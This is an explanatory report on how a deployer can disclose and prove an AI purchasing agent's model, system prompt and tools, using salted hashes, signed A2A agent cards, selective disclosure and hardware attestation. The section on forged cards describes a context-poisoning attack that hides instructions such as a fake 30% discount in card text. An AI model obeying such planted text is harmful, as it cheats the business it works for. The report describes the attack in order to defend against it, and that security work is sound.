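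The main thing a counterparty needs to know about an agent's tools is what the agent can do with them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists tool access among the claims worth certifying, along with how much the agent may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive information. It also suggests certifying an agent's capabilities. If stronger agents turn out to be better at manipulating weaker ones, a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

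### How much of the system prompt to show

The system prompt is the hardest attribute to handle, because the text that would best explain the agent's behaviour may also contain its user's secrets. The prompt may also have several layers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the provider sets core rules that nobody else can override, the deployer adds instructions for its product, and users' settings come last. Most providers keep their prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. The 109 users surveyed for the paper overwhelmingly wanted more transparency, but the survey did not cover counterparties.

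Few providers publish their prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their frontier systems. In April 2026, software developer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Either he did not count xAI's public repository or xAI had stopped updating it.

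Anthropic's archive of published prompts goes back to July 2024 and includes superseded versions, but it covers only the Claude website and mobile apps. It doesn't apply to the programming interface a deployer would use to build a purchasing agent, or to the company's own agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Even for the apps, the published text is incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could describe detailed rules for using it. The model attributed these rules to extra instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison had already found in April that Anthropic left its tool descriptions out of the published prompts.

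In any case, the valve maker needs to know about the deployer's prompt, and the deployer has three main options.

The deployer could publish the whole prompt. If the prompt includes the most the customer will pay, publishing it would ruin the customer's bargaining position, but the deployer could keep the price limit in a separate hidden field and publish only the rules of conduct. Readers would then have to keep up with edits, and a supplier with forty customers is unlikely to read every edit to forty prompts. Edits can come days apart. Neumann and colleagues reproduce changes that xAI made to one of its Grok prompts in July 2025. The company deleted a line encouraging well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims on the 9th, added a similar one on the 12th, and changed other instructions on the 15th.

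The deployer could instead publish a hash of the prompt, which would show the valve maker when the prompt changed without revealing its contents. Or it could have an auditor read the prompt and sign a statement about it. These two options work best together, but only if the hash doesn't reveal the prompt.

### Hashing a prompt without leaking it

Suppose the deployer uses the same template for all its customers, and the only part a rival supplier doesn't know is the price limit, a whole number of dollars below $100,000. If the deployer publishes a plain hash of the prompt, the rival can find the customer's limit by trying every possible value, which would take an ordinary laptop about a second. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* describes the same attack on a person's age, which takes about a hundred guesses.

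The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the deployer adds to the prompt before hashing it. The rival must then guess the salt as well as the price limit. The guide requires at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. A machine that tried a trillion salts a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all against a single price limit.

The deployer keeps the salt secret until it has to prove what the prompt said. If the valve maker disputes an order, the deployer gives the prompt and the salt to an arbitrator, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the one the valve maker received when the order was placed. The deployer cannot pass off a different prompt, because its hash would not match. The arbitrator still needs evidence from the machine to know that the agent was running that prompt.

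The deployer should keep the same salt while the prompt stays the same and generate a new one with each edit. If it used a new salt for every order, the hash would change every time, and the valve maker could no longer tell whether the prompt had changed. If the deployer also uses a different salt for each supplier, two suppliers who compare hashes can't tell whether they received the same instructions.

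The deployer also has to define which text it hashes. Willison found a placeholder for the current date and time in the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt. If a purchasing agent's prompt has one too, a hash of the completed text could change with every session even though nobody had edited the prompt. The deployer should hash the template with the placeholder still in it, and include any blocks that its platform adds for particular features.

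An auditor can then describe what the hash doesn't reveal about the prompt. The statement might read: "This prompt requires the agent to confirm the delivery address before every order and contains no instruction to abandon accepted orders." The valve maker learns what it needs without seeing the price limit. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests something similar for prompts that mix private information with something a counterparty should know, such as whether the prompt contains a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safeguards).

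The next edit to the prompt could make the statement false, so the statement should include the salted hash of the prompt the auditor read. If the agent presents a different hash, the valve maker knows the statement no longer applies.

This depends on a competent and honest auditor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman (2009) found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. A valve maker would be right to ask how many agents an auditor has rejected.

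### Showing different fields to different parties

The salted hash that protects a prompt can also protect individual fields in a signed document, so the holder can prove some fields and keep the others hidden. This is called selective disclosure, and the IETF's *RFC 9901* defines a standard way to do it. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) applies the standard to agent cards and calls the result an SD-Card.

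An SD-Card could carry the purchasing agent's model version as a salted hash. A registry, a trusted service that issues cards, hashes the field's name, its value (`claude-sonnet-4-6`) and a fresh salt together. It puts only the hash in the card, signs the card, and gives the agent the readable version of the field, including the salt. To reveal the version to the valve maker, the agent sends both the card and the readable field. The valve maker hashes the field and checks that the result appears in the card, which proves that the registry signed that value. Another supplier who receives only the card sees the hash and can't read the model version from it.

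The agent also signs a short message addressed to the valve maker, using a private key that matches a public key in the card. Without this step, anyone who had received the card could present it as their own. The recipient must reject a message more than five minutes old.

Like the Agent2Agent card, the SD-Card has no field for the model. The audiences that Nandakumar and Jennings suggest also suit an organisation's internal systems better than trade. The public sees the agent's name, description and skill names. Only internal users see which company operates the agent, and only people diagnosing faults see details of its software version. The valve maker needs both the company's identity and the version details before it accepts an order.

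The agent can only reveal a field whole or not at all, so the registry has to decide how finely to divide the information when it issues the card. In the draft's worked example, the registry hashes the full list of skills as one field, so the agent could not show the public only the skills' names. A deployer that wants to reveal "Claude" to some parties and the exact version to others needs a separate field for each.

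The draft's examples use the same salt for every field, so developers should not copy them directly. The agent reveals a field's salt along with its value, so a supplier that legitimately received one field could use the salt to guess the others. For instance, it could identify the hidden operator by hashing a list of likely companies with that salt.

The draft is also meant to stop recipients from linking an agent's dealings with different parties, but its cards always show an identifier that stays the same when the registry issues new cards. Two suppliers who compared cards would see that they were dealing with the same agent. This is useful for the valve maker, which wants to know its trading partners. A customer that wants to hide how many suppliers it is approaching would need separate cards with different identifiers and keys.

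Hiding a field may not keep its value secret if counterparties know that the agent could reveal it. In the earlier market with versions A and B, every deployer of the more reliable A will prove its version if doing so is free, so the valve maker can infer that a silent agent runs B. IETF's *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (2026), a draft that applies the same technique to records of agents' actions, adds decoy hashes that correspond to no field. These make it harder to tell how much an agent is hiding, but the valve maker can still infer that a silent agent runs B when every deployer of A reveals its version.

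SD-Card was an individual proposal and never became a standard. By September 2026, Nandakumar and Jennings had replaced the draft with a successor.

*Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bill of Materials (BOM) Exchange* (Barton and Qi Yuan, 2026) proposes disclosing considerably more. Its bill of materials, or parts list, covers an agent's language models, any auxiliary agents, the servers that connect it to tools, and the tools themselves, with the version and origin of each. Agents would exchange these lists when they meet, with selective disclosure for sensitive entries. Each side's policy software would then approve, restrict or refuse the interaction.

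The valve maker's policy might approve any order from an agent on a model it has tested, limit agents on unfamiliar models to orders under $5,000, and refuse agents that won't name a model. The session would be bound to the approved list. If the deployer replaced the model during a negotiation, the agent would have to present a new list for the valve maker's software to evaluate. That check would have caught the overnight change before the first odd order. Barton and Qi Yuan describe the technique but report no trial of it, and many deployers would struggle to compile the list. HubSpot's customers, for example, could not fill in the entry for the model.

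### Genuine information that is wrong

All of these formats help show that information is authentic, meaning it comes from the party named on it and nobody has altered it. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that the ID must also belong to the instance presenting it, since an attacker could attach an honest deployer's ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and digital signatures guard against forged IDs. To stop attackers from using someone else's genuine ID, the deployer has to bind the ID to each message, as the SD-Card does with its short signed message.

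An authentic system card can still be inaccurate for the model an agent runs. In the paper's example, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the GPT-4 system card since the initial release. If a deployer had attached that card to an agent running a later version, a counterparty could have confirmed that OpenAI wrote the card and that it was unaltered, but would still have been reading about an earlier model.

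Published prompts can fail in the same way. After Grok produced antisemitic material in July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt that told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison found that this passage appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating its public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

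The same advice applies to a purchasing agent. The software that installs a new model should also write the model field, so that nobody has to remember to. Each test result or system card should give a date and the version it describes, so that the valve maker's software can compare that version with the one now running and flag a mismatch. This check would have caught the outdated GPT-4 card immediately, but it would not catch mistyped or invented results, so *IDs for AI Systems* also suggests regular audits.

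### A disclosure for one purchasing agent

The table shows what the deployer might reveal on the morning after the change of model. Northgate Software and the figures are invented. The public column contains enough information to contact the company responsible. The valve maker gets information that could change how it handles an order, and the arbitrator gets the evidence behind it. From the second column, the valve maker could see that the model had changed overnight but the prompt, which requires an address check, had not. It would then have good reason to think that the new model was ignoring that instruction, and could ask Northgate to fix the problem.

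| Field | Anyone | The valve maker, after proving who it is | An arbitrator, in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Northgate Software, with a contact address | Same | Same, with the responsible manager's name |
| Agent | `northgate-buyer` | `nb-14:0382`, successor to `nb-13` | Same, with links to any sub-agents |
| Customer | Hidden | The customer's legal name | The employee who authorised the order |
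| Model | Claude | `claude-sonnet-4-6`, a fixed version, since 2 December 2026; previously `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Records of the model named in each request |
| System card | Link to the provider's card | Same, marked with the version it describes | Same |
| Test results | Hidden | None yet for `nb-14`; `nb-13` kept 96 of 100 simulated orders on 4 August | Full transcripts |
| Incidents | Address for reporting one | 3 broken orders out of 1,150 on `nb-13`; none out of 6 on `nb-14` | Logs of the disputed order |
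| System prompt | Hidden | Salted hash, unchanged since 4 August; auditor's statement that the prompt requires an address check | Full text and salt |
| Price limit | Hidden | Hidden | Only if the dispute turns on it |
| Tools | Hidden | Can place orders up to $20,000; cannot sign contracts | Full list with versions |
| Memory | Hidden | Keeps notes on past orders with this supplier | The notes on the disputed order |

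## Writing and signing an agent card

Northgate now has to put the details it has decided to reveal into a file that the valve maker's software can read and check. The obvious candidate is the agent card from the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google donated to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Version 1.0, frozen on 12 March 2026, has no field for the model, so Northgate has to add one.

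### What the card contains

An agent normally publishes its card on its own domain, at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Clients can also find cards through registries or at a preconfigured address. Guides from early 2025 give the filename as `agent.json`, which was correct until that July.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the side that starts an exchange the "client" and the side that receives it the "server". Only the server has to publish a card. When Northgate's purchasing agent contacts the valve maker to place an order, it is the client, so it can read the valve maker's card without having one. It would need a card only if suppliers also sent it requests, for instance to offer quotations. A designer who wants sellers to learn about buyers' agents therefore has to go beyond the protocol's rules, by having the buyer publish a card voluntarily or attach the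 same information to its messages.

An agent card's eight required fields are the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and the formats it accepts and those it produces. The six optional fields cover the organisation behind the agent, its documentation, an icon, authentication (two fields), and signatures. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* gives a schema with the same fields, none of which is for the model.

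Two of the field names could mislead someone looking for the model version. The `version` field holds only the deployer's own version number for the agent, so Northgate, which deploys the purchasing agent, could change the model without changing that number. The `provider` field is for the organisation that offers the agent, which in this card is Northgate, not Anthropic, the model's provider.

Leaving the model out fits the protocol's aim. A2A is meant to let agents from different companies work together while remaining opaque to each other, meaning that neither needs access to the other's internal state, memory or tools. Ghumare adds the model to that list. Opacity lets Northgate connect its agent to forty suppliers without showing them how it works, and rebuild the agent without breaking those connections. The protocol doesn't require an agent to reveal its model, but a deployer can still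 choose to reveal it.

Deployers differ on whether the model belongs in an agent's description. Storyteq tells developers, in the documentation for its own agents, not to expect model selection in the card. EventCatalog's format for cataloguing a company's software, described in *Model metadata*, has optional fields for the model's provider, name and version. A hand-written entry can easily go wrong. One of EventCatalog's examples pairs the name `claude-sonnet-4-5` with the version "20241022", although Anthropic's snapshot of that model is dated 20250929.

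### A card with the model added

A2A lets deployers add information through extensions. An extension is an entry in the card's `capabilities` field with a unique identifier, a description, a flag that makes it compulsory for clients, and a `params` section that can hold anything. The specification doesn't define an extension for the model, so Northgate would have to write its own or agree on one with its suppliers. Its card might look like this, with web addresses and long codes shortened:

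```json
{
  "name": "northgate-buyer",
  "description": "Receives quotations for industrial parts and places orders.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Northgate Software", "url": "…" },
  "version": "14.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "…", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "extendedAgentCard": true,
    "extensions": [{
      "uri": "…/model-disclosure/v1",
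      "description": "Model version and system prompt in use",
      "required": false,
      "params": {
        "modelProvider": "Anthropic",
        "modelVersion": "claude-sonnet-4-6",
        "fixedVersion": true,
        "inUseSince": "2026-12-02",
        "promptHash": "sha256:9f2c…41d7",
        "issuedAt": "2026-12-02T06:00:00Z",
        "expiresAt": "2026-12-09T06:00:00Z"
      }
    }]
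  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quotations",
    "name": "Receive quotations",
    "description": "Reads a supplier's quotation and replies to it.",
    "tags": ["purchasing"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "eyJh…", "signature": "QFdk…" }]
}
```

Northgate wants strangers to see only that the agent runs a Claude model, so it would not publish this version. A2A allows a second, extended card for clients that have logged in. The public card would include the model family and the line `"extendedAgentCard": true`, and the valve maker's software would log in and request the extended card.

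The prompt hash is the salted one. The expiry date has to go in the extension because the A2A card has no expiry field. After 9 December, the valve maker should treat the model as unknown until Northgate issues a new card. Software that doesn't recognise the extension will ignore everything in it, including the date.

Northgate should leave `required` set to false. If it were true, the agent would have to return an error to any client that didn't support the extension, which at first would be nearly all of them.

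A plain `model` field at the top of the card would work badly because the specification recommends that software ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so many clients would drop it. A client that dropped the field before checking the signature would also reject a genuine card, because the text it checked would differ from the text Northgate signed.

Model information in a correctly placed extension can still be lost. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card that keeps the name, description, addresses, version and skills but omits the signatures and the capabilities, which hold the extension. Many cards are also malformed. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports an August 2026 search of the company's catalogue of programming interfaces. Only 65 of 22,341 organisations published a card, and software that follows the standard could read ten of them. Some of the others wrote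 `capabilities` as a list, which leaves no proper place for an extension. Organisations with better-run interfaces were more likely to have a faulty card, because they had published early and had received no notice that the format had changed. The catalogue leaves out agents on private networks, but a supplier that required a valid card today would turn away most of its customers.

### Signing and checking

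The same JSON data can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, but a signature is valid only for the exact characters that were signed. The signer and the verifier therefore first convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. For example, `{"version": "14.0.0", "name": "northgate-buyer"}` becomes `{"name":"northgate-buyer","version":"14.0.0"}`, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces.

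Northgate signs the card in four steps:

1. It removes the `signatures` field, which cannot cover itself, and any optional fields that it left at their default values.
2. It writes what remains in canonical form.
3. It writes a short header naming the signing method and the key, for example `ES256` and `northgate-2026-08`. The header may also give a web address where clients can find the public key.
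4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, signs the result with its private key, and puts the header and signature into the card.

The valve maker's software repeats the first two steps on the card it received, finds the public key, and checks that the signature matches. If anyone has changed `claude-sonnet-4-6` to another name since Northgate signed the card, the check fails.

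A check can fail even when no one has tampered with the card, because the rule about default values is easy to get wrong. If Northgate explicitly writes `"streaming": false`, the signed text keeps that line, but it omits an empty list of extensions. Software that handles either case differently will reject a card no one has altered. Using the signing functions in A2A's official software kits is safer than writing new ones. Ghumare shows that the Python kit also reports missing and invalid signatures as separate errors, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

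Finding the right key is the step that needs the most care. If the valve maker downloads the key from the address in the header, whoever wrote the card has chosen the key. A forger could create a new pair of keys, sign a false card with the private one, publish the public one at that address, and pass the check. The valve maker should save Northgate's public key when the two companies sign their contract, or accept only key addresses on Northgate's domain.

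A valid signature from the right key establishes that Northgate made the declaration, but the valve maker still has to decide whether to believe it. That decision depends on matters outside the card, such as whether Northgate has kept earlier cards up to date and whether it would have to pay for a false one. The valve maker might accept Northgate's word on a $2,000 order but want an auditor's statement before a $20,000 one.

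Signing is optional in A2A, and in practice checking the signatures is optional too. In the agent-building framework AG2, a developer has to switch on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Northgate could sign every card and gain nothing if its suppliers' software never checks the signatures.

### The model changes and the signature still verifies

Suppose that at two in the morning on 5 December, a Northgate engineer changes the agent's configuration to use a smaller model to cut costs, but nobody updates the card. At nine, the valve maker's software downloads the card, converts it to canonical form, finds the right key and verifies the signature. The card doesn't expire for another four days, so every check passes even though the card names the wrong model.

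The signature's calculation uses no data from the server that runs the agent, so no change on that server can make the check fail. The valve maker could not tell the engineer's change from a deliberate lie, or from a case where the provider had since pointed the same model name to a new model.

An expiry date limits the damage from a forgotten card, but only if renewing the card involves checking the model again. A scheduled job that signed the same text every week would keep a card with the wrong model name from ever expiring. The software that installs the model and writes the model field could also sign the card, and block the agent from starting if the card didn't match the configuration. The engineer's change would then have either produced a new card or stopped the agent. This would prevent mistakes, but Northgate controls the process and could bypass it. The valve maker would need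 evidence from the hardware to check the declaration against the running software.

The valve maker should also save a copy of the card with each order. A2A doesn't require a deployer to keep old cards, so if Northgate replaces the file, the signed copy might be the only proof of what it had declared.

### Forged, copied and outdated cards

Ghumare cites two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In the first, called shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so clients deal with the attacker instead. A supplier might notice the unfamiliar domain, and its software should find that the signature no longer matches the card.

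The attacker can avoid the failed check by deleting the signature. The card then looks like any other unsigned card, so software that accepts unsigned cards will accept it. The valve maker should therefore record which customers sign their cards and treat an unsigned card from one of them as a warning.

The second attack, context poisoning, hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts. If the valve maker's sales agent reads the whole card, a sentence such as "suppliers have agreed to a 30% discount" could end up in its prompt. A signature doesn't prevent this, because a malicious deployer can sign a poisoned card. A sudden concession that the agent can't justify may be a sign of the attack. The best defence is to have ordinary software read the fields it needs and never pass the free text to the model.

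The A2A card has a name but no unique agent identifier, and anyone can call an agent `northgate-buyer`. An impostor could also attach Northgate's genuine card to a fraudulent order, and the card's signature would still verify. The valve maker would discover the fraud when it sent a confirmation to the address in the card and Northgate had no record of the order. To catch it earlier, the valve maker should require a signature on the order itself, much like the SD-Card's short signed message.

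Deployers can cause similar confusion by reusing agent names. If Northgate retired the agent and gave its name to an unrelated one, the new agent would inherit the old one's eight-month record of good conduct. The valve maker might notice the prompt hash, model and skills all change on the same day, but a permanent identifier that Northgate never reuses would make the replacement obvious.

Outdated copies are a more ordinary problem. Downloading a card before every message would be slow, so the specification encourages clients to store it for a period that the server sets. Suppose that period is 24 hours and the valve maker downloads the card at 5 p.m. on 1 December. Northgate changes the model overnight and immediately publishes a correct new card. The valve maker's software may still use the old card until 5 p.m. the next day, after a full day of orders.

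When the 24 hours are up, the client usually checks with the server whether the file has changed, and the server compares a short label called an ETag. The specification lets the server derive this label from the card's `version` field. If Northgate has changed the model but not the version number, the label stays the same and the server reports no change. The valve maker could then keep the old card for weeks. Someone could detect the fault by downloading the card afresh and finding new contents under the old number. Northgate can avoid the problem by deriving the label from a hash of the card, which the specification also allows. It could also put the model version in an extension attached to each message, so that the valve maker wouldn't depend on a stored card.

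The last group of failures involves the signing key. If a thief copies Northgate's private key, the thief's cards will pass every check. Northgate should keep a list of every card it signs, because it may discover the theft only when a supplier asks about a card that Northgate never issued. It should then withdraw the key and tell its suppliers, because those that saved the public key will otherwise keep accepting the thief's cards. The thief can also write any date into the `issuedAt` field, so a supplier can trust an old card only if its own records show that it received the card before the theft.

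If Northgate loses the key by accident, for instance when a disk fails, it can no longer sign cards that suppliers will recognise. The valve maker will see either an expired card or a new one signed with an unknown key, as a forgery would be. A2A lets a card carry several signatures, so Northgate can sign every card with two keys and store them separately. If it loses one, it can use the other to prove that the next card is genuine.

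### Other ways to carry the declaration

Three alternatives to A2A could also carry a model version. They differ in what they identify, but none has a standard place for the model in its core format.

| Carrier | What it covers | Where a deployer could add the model |
|---|---|---|
| A2A card | The deployer's description of an agent | An extension in the card or in a message |
| Signed web request | One request to one website | An extra header covered by the signature |
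| AGTP | An agent, its owner and each of its actions | A new field in the signed record of an action |
| ERC-8004 | An agent's entry on a public blockchain | The entry's metadata or the file it links to |

Signed web requests are the method furthest along in adoption by large internet companies. An IETF working group is developing them under the name Web Bot Auth, using HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Major and Meunier, 2025) describes the basic method. The agent's software signs selected parts of a request and adds a header with the location of its public key. It can also include a number used only once, so that someone who intercepts the request can't resend it.

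Signing each request fixes a weakness of the card, which describes the agent in general and isn't tied to any one request. If Northgate signed each order this way, an impostor could not get an order accepted by attaching a copied card. Northgate could also put the model version in a header and include that header in the signature. The valve maker would then get a dated declaration with every order and would not have to rely on a stored copy that might be out of date. The declaration could still be false, for the same reason as before.

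The group is also considering a card of its own. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) lists the agent's identity, its purpose, how many requests a website should expect from it, and its keys. A website needs these to decide whether to let a bot in, but they would not help the valve maker predict how an agent bargains. However, the draft would set up a public registry of the card's fields, so someone could propose a field for the model.

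Web Bot Auth is still being standardized. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the original proposal as individuals, and the IETF working group's own draft replaced it in August 2026. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, so the work is running late. Few agents had adopted it by the end of 2025, when ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests.

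The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is more ambitious and much less established. Chris Hood of Nomotic proposes it as a separate protocol for agents, with identity built in. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) gives each agent a founding document, whose SHA-256 hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier. A second identifier names the person or organisation responsible for the agent. The agent also signs a record of each response it gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so the hashes would no longer match if someone altered or removed an old record.

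This would give the valve maker a good history of what an agent had done and who was answerable for it, but would not show when the model changed. The signed record has fields for the agent, owner, session, task, request and action, but none for the model. The draft requires a new identifier when an agent changes owner, but not when its model changes. It also lets other parties store an agent's identifier indefinitely and refresh it only when they learn it has been revoked. That is sensible for a permanent identifier, but they would need to check an attached model version much more often.

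The related public log has the same gap. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) requires a log to accept five kinds of event: an agent's creation, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and retirement. It allows people to register further kinds, and a "model changed" event would be a natural addition. Suppliers could then watch the log instead of downloading cards. The main protocol, *AGTP* (Hood, 2026), does have an optional header for hardware evidence, so a server could send proof of its software with a response.

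All of these AGTP documents are individual proposals, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed them. The June versions of the identifier draft and the main protocol draft were due to expire on 3 and 30 December 2026 respectively. Hood mentions deployed implementations but gives no figures for their use. A deployer could use the idea of linked records today, but few counterparties would have software that supported the protocol.

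ERC-8004 moves the agent's entry onto Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company controls. Its designers proposed it in August 2025, and its registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. Each agent gets a numbered token. The token's owner can link it to a file describing the agent and attach short pieces of extra data, such as a model version. Separate registries hold customer feedback and the results of outside checks.

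The valve maker would benefit mainly from a history that Northgate can't quietly rewrite. If Northgate stored `claude-sonnet-4-6` in the entry on 2 December, the blockchain would keep a dated record of it even after the next change. This works only for data stored in the entry itself. If the entry merely links to a file on an ordinary website, Northgate can edit the file without leaving a trace on the blockchain, so the entry should include a hash of the file.

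Owners can also transfer ERC-8004 tokens, and an agent's feedback stays with its token. Someone could buy a reliable purchasing agent's token and use it for a different agent, and the valve maker would still see the same number and feedback. AGTP avoids this by issuing a new identifier to a new owner. With ERC-8004, the valve maker would have to check who owns the token before each order. The number of registered agents is also weak evidence of adoption, because anyone can register one for a small fee, even if it never does any business.

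## Proving with hardware which model is running

A signed card would not have exposed the smaller model that Northgate's engineer installed on 5 December, because the signature doesn't depend on what happens on the server. In remote attestation, the server's processor measures the software that the machine loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip, so someone can check remotely what is running.

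The processor does this for a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that it isolates from the rest of the machine and whose memory it encrypts. For an AI agent, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. The cloud company that owns the hardware can't read or alter what is inside. Northgate can't either once the VM has started, provided that the software inside gives Northgate's engineers no way to log in.

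The procedure is easiest to follow when the deployer holds all the files, so suppose for now that Northgate has replaced Claude with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and runs it on a rented server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that attests agents on this kind of server.

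### One order, step by step

Before accepting an order, the valve maker's software sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The signed report has to contain this number. Otherwise Northgate could save a report from when the right model was running and present it again after switching models.

The server then measures its software by hashing it. The processor hashes the confidential VM's starting memory before any of the VM's own code runs. That first hash doesn't cover the weights or the system prompt, which the VM reads from disk later, so software that the processor has already measured must hash those files as it loads them. In a common method that Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes, the software adds each hash to a register that programs can extend but not overwrite:

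new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the file)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. If the server loads the weights and then the prompt, the final value depends on both files and on their order. Northgate could not load a smaller model and then delete the entry, because no later entry would bring the register back to the expected value.

The hash of the weights is reliable only if the program that computed it is. A serving program could load the small model and record the hash of the large one. Imamura addresses this with an open-source server. Anyone can read its code to confirm that it hashes the file it loads, and the earlier measurements show that the machine is running that code.

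The measurements should also cover the serving settings, which are part of the model version, and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves). Omega hashes adapters separately from the base model. Without the adapter hash, a deployer could train an adapter that makes the agent bargain differently and still show the original model's hash.

The model does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, which the main processor's protection does not cover. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected area to them. The GPU and the main processor encrypt the traffic between them, and GPUs on the same server also encrypt their traffic with each other. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation check succeeds. The GPU also signs its own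 report. In the commercial service that Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents, the GPU's evidence covers its firmware and driver, and confirms that confidential mode is on and debugging is off. The hash of the weights still has to come from the software on the main processor.

The main processor now produces its report, which includes a small field that the software can fill. Omega uses this field for the valve maker's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The processor signs the whole report with its hardware key. Because the signature covers the hash of the GPU's report, Northgate can't pair a main processor's report from one machine with a GPU's report from another.

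The valve maker's software checks AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares every measurement with a reference value, the hash that the approved software should produce. The valve maker can compute the reference value itself for open software that always builds to the same file. It can also download an open-weight model's weights and hash them.

Northgate could still try to cheat by relaying. A server running the cheap model could pass the nonce to a second server running the claimed model, then present the second server's report as its own. The valve maker can guard against this by encrypting its messages to the public key in the report. The second server created the matching private key inside its protected area and never releases it, so the first server can't read the messages.

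This protection is weaker than designers hoped. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, because the client checks which software is running but not where the server is. The flaw affected systems already in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The valve maker could reduce the risk by also requiring Northgate's ordinary signature on the attested key, since an outside attacker would then need Northgate's signing key too. That wouldn't help if Northgate itself diverted the connection.

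The valve maker must also know that the order came from the attested server, because Northgate could attest one machine and send orders from another. Omega hashes the input and result of each task and puts both hashes in a new signed report, along with the measurements of the model and the agent. The valve maker can hash the order it received and compare that with the result hash in the report. It can't check the input hash without seeing the customer's instructions. If those instructions are guessable, their hash would need a salt, as a system prompt's does.

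If the engineer had made the same change on this server, the check at nine the next morning would have failed. The signatures, the GPU's report and the prompt's hash would all have passed, but the weights' hash would have been the smaller model's. Before accepting an order, the valve maker would have known which layer had changed.

### What attestation costs

Bodea and colleagues measured these steps on a server with AMD processors and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and a task's input and output about 0.2 seconds. If Northgate's agent repeated every step for each of forty orders in a day, attestation would take about 17 minutes. But the server can store the first three results and reuse them until something changes. Attestation would then take 25.5 seconds once and 0.2 seconds per order, or about 34 seconds for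 the day. A larger model would take longer to hash, but only when the server loads it.

Running the agent inside the protected area also slows it down. Bodea and colleagues found that each step in a set of web tasks took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These comparisons exclude the time spent computing measurements and come from an unfinished prototype that lacked Omega's planned isolation between agents and its measured startup. The researchers estimate that the isolation would add no more than 0.03%.

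The GPU accounts for little of the delay. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs slows most queries by less than 7%. Most of that slowdown comes from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU, so it shrinks when the GPU has more computing to do per transfer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. A purchasing agent that exchanges a few messages per order could easily tolerate this delay.

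### Standard fields for the evidence

A supplier with many customers can't write new checking software for each of them, so the reports need common fields. The IETF already has a standard format for attestation evidence, the Entity Attestation Token, but it defines no fields for AI models. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a set. The format's name for a field is a "claim". These are the ones that a trading partner would find most useful:

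| Claim | Contents | Use to the valve maker |
|---|---|---|
| `ai-model-id` | A globally unique name for the model | Looking up tests of that model |
| `ai-model-hash` | A hash of the weights and architecture | Seeing whether the model has changed |
| `input-policy-digest` | A hash of the rules on what input the agent may work with | Seeing whether those rules have changed |
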